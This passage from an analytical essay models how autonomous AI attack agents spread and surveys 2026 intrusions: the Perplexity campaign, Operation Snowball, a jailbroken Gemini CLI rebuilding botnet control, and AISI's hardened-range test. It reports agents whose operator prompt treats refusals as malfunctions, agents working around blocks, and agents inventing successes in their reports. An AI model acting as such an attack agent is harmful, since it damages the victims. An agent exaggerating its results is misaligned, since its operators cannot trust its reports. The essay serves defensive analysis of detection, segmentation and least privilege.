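The number of footholds shrinks only if defenders remove them faster than the agent gains new ones. In the earlier notation, defenders remove a share of 1 ÷ *d* each day, so the number grows at a daily rate of *r* − (1 ÷ *d*) and shrinks only if *r* × *d* is less than 1.

Nobody removed the Toronto worm from machines during the experiment, so its growth gives an estimate of *r*. The worm held an average of 20.4 machines after seven days, which would be consistent with it taking five days to spread from one machine to half of the 33. If so, *r* was about 0.56 a day (the natural logarithm of 16.5, divided by 5), and the population would shrink only if the average foothold lasted less than about 1.8 days. Using the seven-day average instead gives a lower *r* of 0.43 and a limit of 2.3 days, because the worm's growth slowed as it ran out of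 machines it could take.

The researchers had deliberately made this small network vulnerable and given it no defenders, so the calculation shows only how quickly a company might have to respond if an agent spread as easily as this one did.

Companies often take longer than that to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues cite Mandiant's median time to detection as ten days. If footholds lasted ten days and the agent kept gaining new ones at the Toronto rate, the population would double every day and a half. To shrink a population whose footholds last that long, defenders would have to keep *r* below 0.1, which means fewer than one new foothold per day for every ten existing ones.

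The comparison with Mandiant's figure is rough because the figure measures the time until someone notices an intrusion, and removing the intruder takes longer. The figure is also a median, so half of the intrusions took more than ten days to detect, and a few very long ones could raise the average considerably. On the other hand, one alert about a worm could lead a company's security team to many infected machines at once.

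With household devices, defenders would have more time per machine but far more machines to clean. Anthropic's slowest estimate is 150 hours for each new installation. A population that doubled in that time would have an *r* of about 0.11, and footholds would have to last less than nine days. For a botnet the size of XCPE, with 1.3 million boxes, defenders would have to clean or isolate about 144,000 a day. The FBI cleaned hundreds of routers in the whole KV operation. Cleaning or isolating so many devices would almost certainly require internet providers or manufacturers to act on many at once.

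A single large clean-up only delays an agent that keeps spreading afterwards. If the number of footholds doubles every week, removing 90 per cent of them sets the agent back about 23 days, and removing 99 per cent about 46. After the XCPE takedown, Google similarly warned that lasting disruption would require it to keep targeting the infrastructure.

Cleaning also achieves less if the machine remains vulnerable, as the KV routers did. Suppose that *r* is 0.56 at first, footholds last three days, and every cleaned machine can be infected again. In a simple model in which the agent picks its targets at random, about 40 per cent of the vulnerable machines would be infected at any time, however long the defenders kept working. If the defenders also fixed each machine they cleaned, the agent would gradually have fewer targets.

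Defenders can also lower *r* before any infection starts. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses, and dividing networks so one compromised machine can reach fewer others. Engadget reports that Anthropic points to a British law that bans easy-to-guess default passwords on household devices. Such a law does little for devices people already own, so it would lower *r* slowly, as people replaced those devices.

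## Attack agents against working defences

Patching, good passwords and divided networks can keep an agent from gaining a foothold. Two criminal campaigns in autumn 2026 met defences like these. In one, an AI agent attacked Perplexity, an AI search company, for two weeks and got nothing, but the same operation broke into two other companies. In the other, called Operation Snowball, an agent attacked a European telecoms provider for more than two weeks.

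### Two weeks at Perplexity

The attacker wanted credentials that could call two advanced AI models through Bedrock, much like the key thieves Amazon had found using ARTEX. According to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026), the attacker opened the first accounts at Perplexity between 24 and 28 October. On 2 November, after quieter exploration, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, trying about 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's web interface.

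Perplexity limited how many requests each account could make, but the agent switched to a new account whenever it reached the limit. It used about 290 proxy addresses and more than 40 accounts with disposable email addresses. The limit depended on each customer having only one account, which Perplexity's sign-up process did not ensure.

However, the agent could reach no more with 40 accounts than with one. Perplexity credits two controls. The first checked the real destination of requests from Perplexity's servers at the moment of connection. Those servers can open links for users, and the agent submitted links meant to make a server fetch cloud credentials from an internal address. Disguising the links didn't help, because the control checked where the server was actually connecting. The second control checked whether an account had permission for what it requested, and denied the agent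 administrator rights and other customers' data.

The agent also guessed more than 3,300 names of files that might contain secrets. AWS's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours, though some probably failed only because the file didn't exist.

According to Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026), each account showed only part of the campaign, but Perplexity recognised it because the company's own agent platform grouped the accounts by shared internet addresses, email domains and outside servers. Perplexity then tightened its network restrictions and blocked some services the attacker was using. The attacker opened the last accounts on 6 November and stopped within two days, perhaps because of the new blocks or a lack of results.

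This account comes from Perplexity, which sells the platform it credits with detecting the attack. The agent never gained a foothold in Perplexity's systems, so the case doesn't show how well the company would have contained an intruder that did.

### Further in at two other companies

On 4 November, Perplexity scanned an outside server that appeared in several of the agent's requests. The attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly readable there. The files showed that the operation used Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating attack agents, and that it was also attacking two other companies. Perplexity warned both that day but has not named them.

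According to the files described in Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository at the first company. Someone had deleted the token from the current code, but nobody had cancelled it. The agent used it to take administrative control of the customer's workspace and then obtained temporary AWS credentials, but these lacked permission to use Bedrock.

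The second company had left a management interface exposed on a demonstration system. The agent logged in and installed an implant, a program that would run the agent's commands. Over 15 hours, the implant contacted the attacker about 1,000 times and collected stored passwords and cloud credentials. The implant may have stayed active longer, because both intrusions were still under way when Perplexity sent its warnings. The agent tried to reach Bedrock through the company's gateway, which rejected the attempts.

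The agent got further at these companies because each had left a way in that required no new software flaw. Cancelling the token or closing the interface would have blocked that route. The agent still did not get what its operator wanted. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that none of the three campaigns obtained credentials able to call the two models. But control of a customer's workspace and a collection of passwords are serious losses.

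Most of what Perplexity knows about these two intrusions comes from the agent's own summaries. Perplexity did not test the stolen credentials, and it warned that agents can misread a response or exaggerate their access. Check Point found that ARTEX agents invented successes. An agent seems less likely to invent a failure, so the reports that the agent could not access Bedrock are probably more reliable than the reports of what it collected.

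### Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, discovered Operation Snowball through another directory that an attacker had left open. The directory contained more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash. Its prompt, about 78,000 characters long, included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals.

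The operator chose part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and sometimes sent messages as short as "Go on". Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* quotes Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, as saying that the agent was not rogue, because it did exactly what its operator had programmed it to do.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent entered through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, a telephone system. It then used a flaw known since 2020 to take over a machine connected to several internal networks, and one known since 2013 to gain another foothold. Cisco had fixed the BroadWorks flaw in August, but according to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*, CISA didn't add it to its list of flaws under active attack until 10 November, two days after Malbear published its findings. A company that waited for that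 listing before patching would have been too late to block this attack.

Endpoint security blocked one of the agent's attempts to exploit a known Linux flaw, and the agent changed its approach without direction from the operator. It also carried on after the defences blocked a tool it was using to pass traffic through the network.

Malbear bases its account of the break-in on the transcripts, which it says also show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory data. The evidence for the most alarming claims is weaker. The agent reported that it had reached subscribers' billing records and a database, still using its default password, that held what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear does not say whether it checked these claims with any victim, how much data left the network, or whether the agent broke into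 all 13 organisations it attacked on the provider's infrastructure.

### Recognising an attack and limiting its reach

Malware detection looks for known malicious programs or suspicious behaviour. It helps against an agent that downloads a familiar tool, but the agent can try another tool or write one. Blocking known control servers has a similar weakness.

Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a criminal who used Google's AI agent to control eight computers in a dental clinic. In March 2026, firewalls and antivirus software began blocking connections to his control server. The agent set up a replacement in six minutes, not counting the time it had spent earlier writing a guide to the old system at his request. The infected computers later reconnected. He needed only a new server because the blocks had left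 the malware on the clinic's computers.

Sophos, a security company, recommends blocking attack techniques as well as disclosed vulnerabilities. For example, a defence that stops programs from reading stored passwords may work against a tool nobody has seen before, but it still has to distinguish an attack from legitimate use.

Other defences limit what an intruder can do even if nobody recognises it. One is segmentation, which divides a network into isolated segments. Suppose an agent takes over 62 per cent of the machines it can reach, as the Toronto worm did on average. It would take over 186 machines on an undivided network of 300, but only about 19 if the network were split into ten isolated segments of 30. In practice, some machines have to communicate across segments, and an agent that takes over one of them can undo much of the benefit. The agent in Operation Snowball took over a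 machine connected to several networks.

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. The temporary credentials at the first of Perplexity's fellow victims could not be used to call models because they lacked that permission. Akamai, which sells security services, identifies a failure of least privilege at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents found a credential that gave access to everything instead of one thing.

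Like quick revocation, short credential lifetimes reduce how many working credentials a thief holds at once. But AWS automatically gives its servers new temporary credentials as the old ones expire, so an implant on a server can keep collecting them. Short lifetimes help most after the owner removes the implant, because the credentials it stole soon stop working.

Limits on outgoing traffic restrict which addresses a machine can contact. If the demonstration system could have contacted only the few addresses it needed, the implant probably could not have reported to the attacker. These limits are weaker if an allowed service accepts files from the public. OpenAI's agents, for example, sent their commands through a Hugging Face dataset.

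### Identity controls that the victim runs

Some of the controls that held in these cases were neither network nor endpoint defences, although under the common-cause argument only those defences remain once customer checks, revocation and registries have failed.

| Control | What it examines | Is it an identity control? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | Whether software or behaviour looks malicious | No | Blocked a step in Operation Snowball, but the agent changed its approach |
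| Check on outgoing requests | Where a request is going | No | Stopped the attempts to reach internal addresses at Perplexity |
| Segmentation | Which machines can communicate | Sometimes | One compromised machine in Operation Snowball connected several networks |
| Permission check | What an account may do | Yes | Denied administrator rights at Perplexity |
| Least privilege | How much an account is allowed to do | Yes | Temporary AWS credentials could not call models |
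| Login requirement | Whether a visitor has a valid account | Yes | Stopped an agent from exploiting a Langflow server |

Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a case from Unit 42 in which an agent found 84 exposed servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and judged one potentially vulnerable. The attack failed because it needed either automatic login or a workflow that the owner had made public, and the server had neither. None of the agent's autonomous attacks in that campaign succeeded, although its operator broke into three other systems by hand.

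A permission check only needs to establish which account is making a request and what that account is allowed to do. Unlike a customer check, it doesn't need to establish who is behind the account. Perplexity did not know who had opened the 40 accounts and did not need to, because none of them had permission to read its secrets.

A stolen account is harder to deal with. At the first of the two other companies, the agent had a real customer's token, so the system gave it all of that customer's access. The permission check could not detect the theft, but it still blocked anything the customer wasn't allowed to do, a partial protection that a customer check does not provide.

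The owner can also require fresh proof of identity for dangerous actions, such as creating an administrator account. They can also plant fake credentials as bait. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends spreading fake identities and credentials widely because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Both measures can catch an intruder that no provider or registry has identified.

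The argument's conclusion is therefore too narrow, because the owners of the systems under attack could still use their own identity controls. These controls work only if each owner has set them up properly, and the owner of an Android television box probably hasn't. So an agent could keep running on neglected devices while failing to break into a well-defended company. In the notation used earlier, the company's controls would reduce *r* but do little to shorten *d* for the television boxes.

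### A hardened network that models broke into

These controls can also fail together. On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with endpoint protection, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

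The models had to obtain a secret derived from the password of the research section's main administrator, which would let them take control of the section's Windows systems. An intruder with that control can change permissions or create new users, so permission checks and least privilege there may fail at the same time, because both depend on the identity system the victim has lost.

The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. A misconfigured router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

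Even so, the result suggests that stronger models could get past the defences that worked in autumn 2026. Operation Snowball used DeepSeek Flash, which its operator may have chosen for its price or its lack of refusals. An operator using GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards might have got further. In AISI's test, the median cost per run was only $168.

Nobody was responding to alerts on AISI's network. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete the task, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. A company with security staff on duty overnight would have had many hours to disconnect a machine or disable an account, provided the staff recognised something the agent did as an attack.
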